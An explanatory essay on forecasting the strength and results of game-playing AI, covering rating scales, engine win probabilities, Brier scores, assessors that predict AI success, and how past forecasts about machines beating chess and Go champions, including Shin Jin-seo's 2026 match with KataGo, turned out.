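An expected score of *E* = 0.64 and a draw rate of *d* = 0.72 give 28% wins and no losses. With a draw rate of 20%, the same expected score would give 54% wins and 26% losses. The draw rate depends on the players, the time they have and the opening. Top engines with enough time draw nearly every game against one another from balanced openings, so testers often start them from positions that favour one side. The choice of positions affects the ratings.

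### Why engine and human ratings don't match

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If the organisers of an engine list added 500 points to every engine's rating, their forecasts for games between engines would stay the same, but the engines' apparent lead over people would grow by 500 points without any engine becoming stronger. Only games between people and engines can establish how far apart the two scales are, and people now score too rarely against top engines for those games to be useful.

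Stockfish 15.1 had more than 4000 points on some engine lists. Suppose a grandmaster has 2800 points on the human list and an engine has 3600 on an engine list. Taken at face value, the 800-point difference gives the engine an expected score of 0.99 per game. If the engine list is 400 points too high relative to the human one, the true figure is 0.91, and if it is 400 points too low, the figure is 0.999. A forecaster would need to know how the two lists are offset to predict whether the human will get a draw in a ten-game match.

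Regan has tried to avoid this problem by rating the moves themselves. His "intrinsic performance rating" compares a player's choices with a strong engine's analysis, without considering results or opponents. He rates Deep Blue at 2850–2900 in each of its matches against Kasparov, and Kasparov below 2600. The uncertainty is 225 to 300 points either way, because a short match contains few moves. Kasparov won the 1996 match despite his lower rating. He may have been lucky, or he may have set problems for Deep Blue that a count of errors doesn't measure. Another possibility is that judging moves by an engine's analysis favours another machine.

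### What an engine's win probability means

An engine's win probability is based almost entirely on the position on the board, which ratings don't take into account. Stockfish's developers derived its win probability by counting how often positions with a given evaluation led to a win in games Stockfish played against itself, with 60 seconds for each side and 0.6 seconds added per move. This probability estimates how often White would win if Stockfish played both sides from there at that speed. KataGo's estimate has a similar meaning because it also comes from self-play.

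The forecast changes if a person takes over the position from an engine. Suppose White is winning, but only by finding the single correct move 12 times in a row. An engine that finds each move with a probability of 99.9% will succeed 98.8% of the time, so it may correctly report a winning chance of about 99%. That figure would be far too high for a human who finds each move with a probability of 90%, and who will therefore succeed 28% of the time.

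The error can also go the other way. An evaluation of 0.0 means an almost certain draw between two copies of Stockfish, but an amateur playing Stockfish from the same position will lose. According to the Stockfish documentation, a player with a negative evaluation can still win against a weak opponent.

A forecaster can correct for this by counting the results of comparable games. If the engine showed 90% for one side in 1,000 positions from games between players of a certain strength, and that side won 700 of those games, 70% is a better forecast for such players. This correction is hard to make for a human against a superhuman engine, because very few of those games include positions where the human is ahead.

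### Forecasting progress

Forecasters most often predict how strong future engines will be by extrapolating a trend, which requires a series of measurements and a reason to expect the trend to continue. In *Chess and Informatics*, Regan (2017) cites a forecast that Hsu and colleagues made in 1990, seven years before Hsu's chips beat Kasparov. They expected a machine that examined a billion positions a second to search 14 or 15 plies deep and reach a rating of 3400.

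The effect of faster hardware on a chess program's rating can be forecast in two steps. The first is to estimate how much deeper the program will search. With 35 legal moves per position, alpha-beta search must examine at best about six times as many positions for each extra ply, so a machine five times faster gains a little less than one ply. The second is to convert that depth into rating points. If each extra ply had added 100 points in earlier tests (an invented figure), the program should gain about 90 points on the faster machine.

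The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the second depends on a pattern that may not last. In 2015, desktop engines had ratings of up to 3380 on one list. Two years later, Stockfish examined only 70 million positions a second in its match with AlphaZero. Engines had apparently come close to 3400 with less than a tenth of the speed that Hsu and colleagues assumed, because programmers had improved the evaluation and the choice of lines to search. This comparison doesn't test the forecast cleanly, though, since the engine list and the human scale have different zero points.

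A trend can also end because its measure stops registering improvement. Once nearly every game between the best engines ends in a draw, a better engine can barely raise its score. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on forecasting AI systems, describes a more recent trend, in which the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, more data and larger networks. As with search depth in chess, the forecaster still has to infer the ability that people care about from the quantity that follows the trend.

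A forecaster can also use a reference class, a set of similar past developments, and look at how long they took. In chess, 16 years passed between the first program with a master's rating in 1981 and Deep Blue's victory in 1997. A master has about 2200 rating points and a world champion about 2800, a gap of three 200-point steps, so each step took a little over five years. A player one step above an opponent scores about 75% against them. Regan reports estimates of how many such steps separate a beginner from a champion: 11 in chess, 14 in shogi (Japanese chess) and more than 20 in Go. Multiplying the number of steps in another game by five years would give a forecast, but one game is a very small reference class, and a step in Go may not take as long as a step in chess.

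Expert panels can consider evidence that a trend curve leaves out, such as a promising method that hasn't yet produced results. Organisers ask each expert for a probability or a date and usually report the median. The question has to define success, for example by stating whether the program must win a whole match and how much hardware it may use. Adding more experts does little to correct a mistake they all share. If they all think nobody can write a good evaluation function for Go, the median will reflect that belief.

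In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. At a price of 30 cents, someone who believes the probability is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and this buying raises the price. The price therefore serves as a forecast. It is a less reliable forecast for distant events, because buyers' money is tied up until the contract pays. With interest at 4% a year, a dollar payable in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a contract on an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance would trade at about 34 cents. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says that researchers had hardly explored using prediction markets to forecast AI.

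### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability and a deadline. Someone who says only that engines will "soon" solve a problem can never be proved wrong, and so can't learn from the outcome. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an engine wins nine games out of ten, and each of three forecasters gave a single probability for every game.

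| Forecast of a win | Penalty for each of the 9 wins | Penalty for the other game | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The forecaster who said 90% has the best score and is also the calibrated one, since the engine won 90% of the games. This is no accident. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

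*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Forecasters therefore can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or by playing safe. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast still has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a forecast of 90% would raise it to 0.25. A score of 0.21 may thus reflect a perfect forecaster and an unpredictable event.

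Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. Suppose an engine wins five of ten games against various opponents. A forecaster who gives it a 50% chance in every game is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives it an 80% chance in five games, of which it wins four, and a 20% chance in the other five, of which it wins one. This forecaster is also calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, by separating the likely wins from the unlikely ones.

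Scores also mean little until they cover many events. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence, there is about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will be right. An observer of chess engines can score thousands of move forecasts in a week and hundreds of game forecasts in a season. But there is only one date on which a program first beats the world champion at a given game, so a good forecast of that date may have been luck.

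### Predicting AI systems from outside

A chess observer who can't predict a program's moves can forecast the result instead, and some researchers recommend this approach for AI systems in general. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan has called for a science of "machine behaviour", which studies what machines do in the world, among people and other machines. Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares a researcher in this field to a biologist who watches a flock of birds. The engineer who built a system tests it against a specification, but an observer needs only its behaviour. The Lichess study took this approach, comparing engines and people only by their moves.

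Observation becomes forecasting when the researcher commits to a probability beforehand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that forecasters should usually predict whether a system's output will be correct or safe, without trying to predict the output itself. In chess, this would mean estimating whether the engine's next move will keep the win, whatever the move is. The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest expected penalty that any forecaster from a given group can achieve:

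*Q* = min *E*[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)]

Here *p̂* is the forecast, *v* the outcome and *S* a penalty such as the Brier score. The minimum is over all forecasting methods that stay within fixed limits on time, data or computing power, so the same engine can be predictable for one group and unpredictable for another. A deterministic engine has *Q* = 0 for anyone who can run a copy, and a much higher value for people at the board with three minutes to think. A low *Q* isn't necessarily good, because a program that always loses is perfectly predictable.

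The forecast can come from a person, from the system itself or from a separate model. An engine's win probability is an example of the second kind. Such forecasts can be good, but they require running the system, and further training can spoil their calibration. A separate model that learns from past tests is called an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (2025) defines it as a function that takes a single task and returns the probability that a particular system will succeed.

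One of the examples in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which programs had to find their way to rewards in a simulated environment. The researchers compared several ways of predicting whether a program would complete a task:

| Forecast based on | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The more common outcome, stated with certainty | 0.453 |
| The success rate of all programs together | 0.248 |
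| Each program's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The program plus three features of the task | 0.154 |
| The program plus all features of the task | 0.148 |

A forecaster who always gives the common outcome a probability of 100% scores 0.453, the share of wrong guesses. Giving it a probability of 54.7% instead requires no more knowledge but improves the score to 0.547 × 0.453 = 0.248. Knowing which program is playing improves the score again, as an Elo rating would. Forecasts based on only three features (the size of the reward, its distance and its position) were almost as good as those based on the full list.

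In another example, an assessor predicted whether versions of the language model GPT-3 would reformat data correctly. The models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.096 for the largest model compared with the assessor's 0.125. But the assessor could reject a task without running the model. Rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. People seem to be worse at predicting failures. They can judge how hard a question is, and language models fail more often on harder questions, but people make little use of this when trying to spot a model's errors.

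Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far, reported in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. They rate a system's abilities on the same scales, where an ability of 4 means that the system solves half of the questions at level 4. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one should expect the system to fail, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

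Zhou and colleagues made their forecasts by training an assessor for each of 15 language models. Each assessor used a question's ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer was to guess, and combined the votes of many decision trees. They measured an assessor's success by AUROC, the probability that a question the model solved had received a higher forecast than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures below are averages from the preprint, with more weight on the more accurate language models.

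| Test questions | AUROC from the ratings | Calibration error | AUROC of a language model trained as assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the language model that read the questions directly. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, presumably because the language model had learned details that didn't carry over. But forecasts from the ratings were less accurate on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, especially for models that reason at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their questions didn't cover all combinations of demands and included too few very hard ones.

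Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models including GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct. The difference matters because GPT-4o solved 71% of the questions, so always predicting success would have been right that often.

One could build such an assessor for a game engine. Leela's policy network often misses correct solutions that begin with a sacrifice, so an assessor for chess puzzles could include whether the solution begins with one as a feature. The assessor's forecasts would depend on the opponents and positions in its training data. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which builds assessors for a contest between groups of game-playing agents, warns that the weights in such a model would have been different if the researchers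 had tested the agents on a different mix of tasks.

Two papers from 2026 examine how little testing a forecast needs. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives an assessor a small sample of a new model's results and has it predict the rest. In one version, the assessor chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It is scored only on results it never sees, which is stricter than earlier work, where an assessor could get a perfect score just by observing every answer.

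*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) works with whole test scores, much as Elo ratings work with game results. The researchers hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores of all the models. For the median model among 84, half of the predictions were within 7.6% of the true score, or about 4.6 points for a score of 60. For ten models, that figure was 15% or more.

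## How accurate were forecasts of when machines would beat champions?

Forecasts of when a machine would beat a champion have been wrong by between one year and about eighty years. The best-known forecast about chess gave a date thirty years too early, while the best-known ones about Go gave dates that were too late. Judging such a forecast requires knowing exactly what the forecaster claimed and what programs could do at the time, and later accounts often misstate one or the other.

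### Chess, 1957 to 1997

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Some sources date the forecast to 1957 and others to 1958. Simon (1998) explained in an email that they made it at a meeting in 1957 and published it in 1958.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length, including Simon's evidence. He mentioned a program that proved theorems, one that learned to tell two written characters apart, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He said only that several programs knew the rudiments of chess, and he warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. He gave the same ten-year deadline to three other forecasts, about mathematics,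 music and psychology, so he probably did not base it on measured progress in chess.

By 1967, programs could beat club players at best. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the lecture, in a match that was not for the world title. The forecast made an exception for rules barring computers from competing, but this doesn't excuse the error, since no program of the 1960s was good enough to contend for the title. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failure to researchers grossly underestimating the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Deep Blue won without modelling human thought.

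The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 paper that compared artificial intelligence to alchemy and said that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack, and his critics treated the loss as a refutation. It showed that his description was out of date, but he had not said that a computer could never beat a person, or set a date. He had argued that good players notice where to look without going through the alternatives one by one, and he doubted that this kind of search alone would take a program very far. Deep Blue is much better evidence against that doubt than Mac Hack. Later readers also took the words of another sceptic, the information science pioneer Mortimer Taube, out of context. He wrote in 1960 that machines could no more play chess than football, meaning that they could not experience the game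 as people do. He did not deny that they could choose good moves.

In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. Regan reports that the bet was for $1,000 against John McCarthy and Newell, and that Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5 in 1978. Other histories say that Levy first bet against McCarthy and Donald Michie, that others joined in until the stake reached £1,250, and that the score was 3.5–1.5. Levy needed only 3.5 points to win the six-game match, so the higher score may include a last game that nobody played.

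Levy won the bet by either account, though he lost a game to Chess 4.7. A bet at even stakes shows only that each side thought it had a better than 50% chance of winning. It also produces one correct forecast and at least one wrong one. If Regan has the names right, this was Newell's second wrong ten-year forecast about computer chess.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. He gave no date, but the prediction was wrong, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

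The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest, forecasting in a 1990 book that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998. He later explained that programs had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players had hardly improved, so he had calculated when programs would catch up.

### Would extrapolation have done better?

Kurzweil's method would also have given a fairly accurate date with other figures. Programs reached master level, about 2200 points, in 1981. In 1988, according to Regan, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. One game can't establish a rating, but if Deep Thought was at about 2500, programs had gained 300 points in seven years. At that pace, they would have gained another 300 and reached a world champion's 2800 in 1995.

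A forecaster could also have started from 1981 alone and guessed the pace:

| Points gained per year | Years from 2200 to 2800 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 2001 |
| 45 | 13 | 1994 |
| 60 | 10 | 1991 |

Even a poor guess of when machines would beat chess champions would have missed by only six years, because chess programs improved so steadily. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes a graph on which their ratings rose in a remarkably straight line for several decades. Computer speed grew exponentially over the same period, so the steady rise in ratings relied on ever larger increases in speed and on better programs.

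Simon and Newell could not have extrapolated ratings in 1957, because there were none. An early forecast would also have been much less precise. Suppose someone in 1970 had rated the best program at 1,500 points and thought it might gain between 25 and 100 a year. The remaining 1,300 points would have taken between 13 and 52 years, putting the date between 1983 and 2022. Extrapolation would therefore have done better than the experts from about 1980, when programs were already approaching the champion's level.

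### Go, 1997 to 2015

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, said in a New York Times article comparing chess with Go that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). His pessimism was reasonable given the programs of the time. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese trainees each gave the leading program, Handtalk, eleven handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before play begins, and one of the trainees still won, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

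Between about 2000 and 2006, Go programs could not make effective use of additional processing power. That changed with Monte Carlo tree search. In its early form, the program judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game many times and counting the wins. If random play won 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, it rated A higher. Programs could now use additional processing power to simulate more games, which improved their play.

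In August 2008, a program of this kind called MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with nine handicap stones. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, worked out what would follow if only the hardware improved:

1. With twice the computing power, MoGo won 63% of its games against its former self, an advantage of about half a stone.
2. A full stone therefore required four times the power, which would take about four years if power doubled every two.
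3. Kim thought he would find the game hard at eight stones, so the program would need 8 × 4 = 32 years to catch up with him.

This calculation gave a date of 2040, which surprised Hearn, since ten years had seemed reasonable to him. He pointed out that it assumed no improvement in the programs, but thought such improvement might shorten the wait by only a decade or so. By 2014, a program had beaten a top professional with four stones. The gap had narrowed by about four stones in six years, when hardware alone should have narrowed it by one and a half. Hearn's intuition turned out to be much more accurate than his calculation, because the calculation left out programmers' improvements.

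Other forecasts from these years depended on which program and years the forecaster looked at. The computer scientist John Tromp, a good amateur Go player, won a $1,000 bet in 2010 by beating a program 4–0. In January 2012 he lost a second challenge 1–3 to the program Zen. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank on a Go server as 1-dan in 2009 and 5-dan in 2012 (a higher dan is stronger). If the best professionals are about equal to a 9-dan amateur, the assumption used on computer-go.info, four more ranks at the same pace would have brought Zen level with them in 2015. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and also expected programs to overtake people in four years.

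By 2014 progress had slowed, and in May of that year Wired asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would win at Go without a handicap. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, the program that had just won with four stones, and had helped invent the search method it used. He said it would take maybe ten years, but that he did not like to make predictions. It took about a year and a half, according to a 2026 Czech retrospective on AlphaGo in SMARTmania. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, though Google DeepMind did not announce the win until 27 January 2016.

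Whether this settled Coulom's question depends on the opponent he had in mind. Fan Hui was a second-dan professional, well below the players who had given Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap. Lee Sedol was certainly strong enough, and he lost five months later. The match with Fan Hui was the first in which a program beat a professional without a handicap on the full board. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) omits the board size when it calls the match the first such win, but the program Fuego had won an even game on a 9-by-9 board in 2009 against Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players.

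### What the trend left out

The trend in earlier Go programs showed how fast one method was improving. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) described that method in *Go-bot, Go*, two months after Coulom's interview. They thought the best solution was to skip evaluating positions entirely and rely on random games, with a little knowledge of Go added. They believed such programs would eventually play as well as the best people, but gave no date. They correctly predicted the result but not the method, since AlphaGo won with a network that had learned to evaluate positions.

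Programmers only began to consider such networks for Go in late 2014, after Coulom made his estimate. Their effect was visible before anyone outside DeepMind had heard of AlphaGo. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the match with Lee, reports that a program by one or two Facebook researchers rose two or three dan ranks in a few months, to 5-dan. A forecaster who updated the trend at the end of 2015 would have predicted an earlier date than one who looked at it in 2014.

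AlphaGo had more money and effort behind it than earlier Go programs, as well as a new method. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, and the version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Go programs at one public event in November 2014 had run on laptops. Brundage points out that AlphaGo with a single graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and that additional hardware raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. He concludes that much of the apparent jump came from comparing a large project with small ones. But hardware can't account for all of it, because MoGo had run on a supercomputer in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap.

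Experts disagreed about how surprising the result was. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Brundage replies that nobody had surveyed the experts properly, and that some had been more optimistic than Coulom. In early 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said it would take five years at most. Experts at another meeting had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Coulom may have been estimating how long it would take without such an effort.

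### The survey question about Go

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, carried out the kind of survey that Brundage found missing, though too late to forecast AlphaGo's victory. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each of the survey's 32 milestones went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. The milestone about Go is easy to misread as a forecast of AlphaGo's victory.

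The question asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only about as many games as those players had played. According to a note to the same question in the follow-up survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life. The program would therefore have to win after training on 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. Even AlphaGo Zero, which won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee, needed 4.9 million games of self-play, or 98 times Lee's total.

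The surveyed experts were forecasting how soon programs would learn Go as efficiently as people. MIT Technology Review omitted that condition in 2017, when it reported that they had expected machines to surpass people at Go in about 2027. It counted this as an error because AlphaGo had already done it. But the survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March, so without the condition the respondents would have been forecasting something that had already happened. AlphaGo's win doesn't show whether their forecast about learning efficiency was right.

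Even with the condition included, the answers depended on how the researchers asked. They asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for its probability by a given year. The two versions produced different forecasts when they should have produced the same one, so Grace and colleagues averaged them.

### Which forecasts people remember

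The table compares the forecasts that implied a date with when machines actually won. For chess, the event is Deep Blue's win in 1997. For Go, it is AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016, except for Coulom's estimate, which people usually compare with the win over Fan Hui.

| Forecaster | Made in | Implied date | Event | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
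| Kurzweil | 1990 | 1998 | 1997 | 1 year too late |
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 | 2016 | 81 years too late |
| Hearn's calculation | 2008 | 2040 | 2016 | 24 years too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2024 | 2015 | 9 years too late |

Averaging these errors would not show how accurate experts are, because the forecasts are not a random sample. People repeat Hut's forecast of a hundred years because it makes a good story. Before the 1997 match, *ComputerChess History* said it might still take "a few years" to defeat Kasparov. That forecast was correct, but hardly anyone repeats it because it was vague and unsurprising.

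If 20 experts each name a date, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong by more than 20 years, the chance that at least one misses by that much is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A journalist who later looks for an error that large will usually find one, even if 18 of the 20 experts did reasonably well.

Successful forecasts can also be selected in hindsight. Brundage brought up Yamashita's forecast after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when it was clear which old forecasts had come close. The trend that Yamashita used had slowed in the meantime, and a new method made up for the slowdown, so his date was close partly by luck. Bowling's answer would have counted as correct if a machine had won at any time up to 2020.

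A survey avoids this problem if someone scores every question. The respondents in 2016 expected machines to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in the middle of 2026. Scorers will have to follow the exact wording, since other milestones had conditions like the one for Go. For example, the StarCraft II milestone requires a program to beat the best players using only video of the screen.

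In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of a set of hard programming problems the best AI system would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% since the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five.

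## Why have forecasts of match results been wrong?

Champions, experts and engines have misjudged individual matches. In most cases they had sound evidence, but it was about an older version of a player or a different kind of opponent. Match results should still be easier to forecast than the year machines will overtake champions, because both players already exist and usually have a record.

### Lee Sedol's forecast

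On 22 February 2016, about two weeks before he played AlphaGo, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee reported Lee Sedol's reasons in the Associated Press article *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui the previous October suggested to him that it was slightly weaker than he was, and he thought it had not had enough time to improve since. He added that the result would be really hard to guess in a year or two.

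By the eve of the match, Lee Sedol no longer expected to win every game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that an explanation of the program's algorithm had persuaded him that it might have acquired some human intuition. Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*, quotes him as saying that he might lose a game if he made "a human mistake". AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

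Lee may have been right about the October version, but his forecast was too confident even if he was. Suppose he led that version by 100 Elo points, which would give him a 64% chance of winning each game. The match ran to five games whatever the score, so his chances would have been:

| Result for Lee | Chance |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 11% |
| 4–1 | 30% |
| 3–2 | 34% |
| Match lost | 25% |

The two scores he named had a combined probability of 41%. He would have needed a rating lead of about 140 points to make them more likely than not, which is more than "slightly" suggests.

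On the same figures, AlphaGo had only a 6% chance of winning at least four of the five games. It is much more likely that AlphaGo had improved since the games Lee studied than that it was lucky, because DeepMind had spent the five months training it further. A 32-year-old professional seldom becomes much stronger in that time, but a program that learns from self-play can. AlphaGo Zero later played its 4.9 million training games in three days, according to SMARTmania.

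The October games also didn't establish an upper limit on AlphaGo's strength. A player with an 87% chance of winning each game wins five in a row about half the time, and one with a 99.9% chance nearly always does, so Fan Hui's 5–0 defeat is consistent with either. Lee could learn more from the moves than from the score. But AlphaGo didn't play for a larger margin than it needed to win, so its play against a weaker opponent could look less impressive than it was. Lee did have some evidence for his forecast, since Fan Hui had won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

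Other forecasters had much the same evidence, and Scientific American published several of their opinions in January 2016. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written a champion draughts program, said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and pointed out that in chess eight years had passed between the first regular wins over grandmasters, in 1989, and Deep Blue's victory. He thought AlphaGo might need another year or two. Like Lee, he expected the program to overtake the best people soon and was wrong mainly about how fast it was improving.

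Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. When she first heard of the challenge, she thought the challenger must have no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. After learning more about AlphaGo, she decided that she was the one who had not known the opponent's strength. Her first reaction overlooked that the challenge was itself evidence of AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind knew how strong its current version was, which outsiders did not, and it was still willing to stake its reputation on a public match. This evidence was weak, since developers can be overconfident, but it was more recent than the October games.

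### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Ten years later, organisers in Seoul marked the anniversary with a three-game match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. Shin had two handicap stones, an advantage of about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose this handicap. Shin said that people could not beat an engine in an even game, but three stones would make him the favourite.

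Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

The Korea Times reports that before the match, many Go experts said even one win for Shin would be a success. Some analysts thought a person might need a six-stone handicap. There was some evidence for their view, since KataGo had beaten professionals who had two-stone handicaps, and sometimes those with three or four. Before he was invited, Shin had never won a practice game with two stones, though he had never lost one with three.

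He told the Kyunghyang Shinmun that he too had at first thought one win would be enough. After he began preparing, he won more of his practice games and came to hope for two wins or even three. According to the reporter 류, he put his chance of winning at under 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60–70% or more if it stayed close to his plan and reached a late contest over points.

| Game | Result for Shin | Moves | Shin's winning chance on screen |
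|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost by resignation | 245 | 99% at the start, then collapsed in the middle game |
| 2 | Won by 4.5 points | 290 | Fell to 89% at one stage |
| 3 | Won by 11.5 points | 221 | Never below 95% |

"One win would be a success" sets a standard for judging Shin and doesn't state a probability, so its accuracy can't be scored. It is also compatible with the result. Suppose that half of Shin's games would turn into fights, and that he wins 10% of those games and 65% of the others. His chance of winning each game is then 37.5%, which gives him a 76% chance of winning at least one game of three and a 32% chance of winning at least two. Experts who believed these figures would have had good reason to call one win a success without being astonished if he won two.

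If the experts did underestimate Shin, they made the same mistake about a human that Lee Sedol made about a machine. They judged Shin by games he played before he spent months preparing for this opponent. Results from other professionals were also a poor guide to Shin, who was probably the best player in the world.

### Did Shin's own estimates hold?

Shin's forecast had two conditions, so its accuracy depends on which one each game met. He lost Game 1, where a fierce battle on the lower side decided the result, and won Game 3, which had little fighting.

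Game 2 is hard to classify. Shin began with a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. He had promised to avoid fighting, but Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he then cut a large group of white stones in two and won the battle that followed. He still had to protect his lead through a long endgame.

If Shin's estimates are taken as 10% and 65%, the penalty is 0.01 for game 1 and 0.12 for game 3. If game 2 counts as a fight, its penalty is 0.81 and the Brier score for the match is 0.31, worse than always saying 50%. If it counts as a late contest, the score is 0.09, which is very good. Shin was talking to journalists and had no reason to define a "fight" precisely, but anyone who wants to score such a forecast has to define the term before the game.

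His estimates also left out the state of the board when a fight begins. A fight at move 30 with an 18-point lead at stake differs from one at move 100, after a quarter of the board has become safe. In game 2, Shin checked the clock before he cut, and said he would not have cut if he had been short of time.

### The 99% winning chance

International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the broadcast's models gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start and a lead of about 18.5 points. He lost game 1. The 99% figure was for a game between strong engines, so the engine was not necessarily wrong, but it was a mistake to treat the figure as Shin's chance of winning.

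A small difference in accuracy is enough to lose such a lead. Shin played about 122 moves in game 1. Losing an average of 0.15 points more per move than KataGo would have erased his 18.5-point lead by the end. He was an estimated 28.8 points behind when he resigned, so he had lost about 0.4 points per move relative to KataGo. If two engines were equally strong, neither would steadily lose points to the other, and an 18.5-point lead would almost certainly win.

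KataGo also gained on Shin in the other games, but they ended before it had erased his lead. He won game 2 by 4.5 points after losing about 14 points of his original lead, and game 3 by 11.5 after losing about 7.

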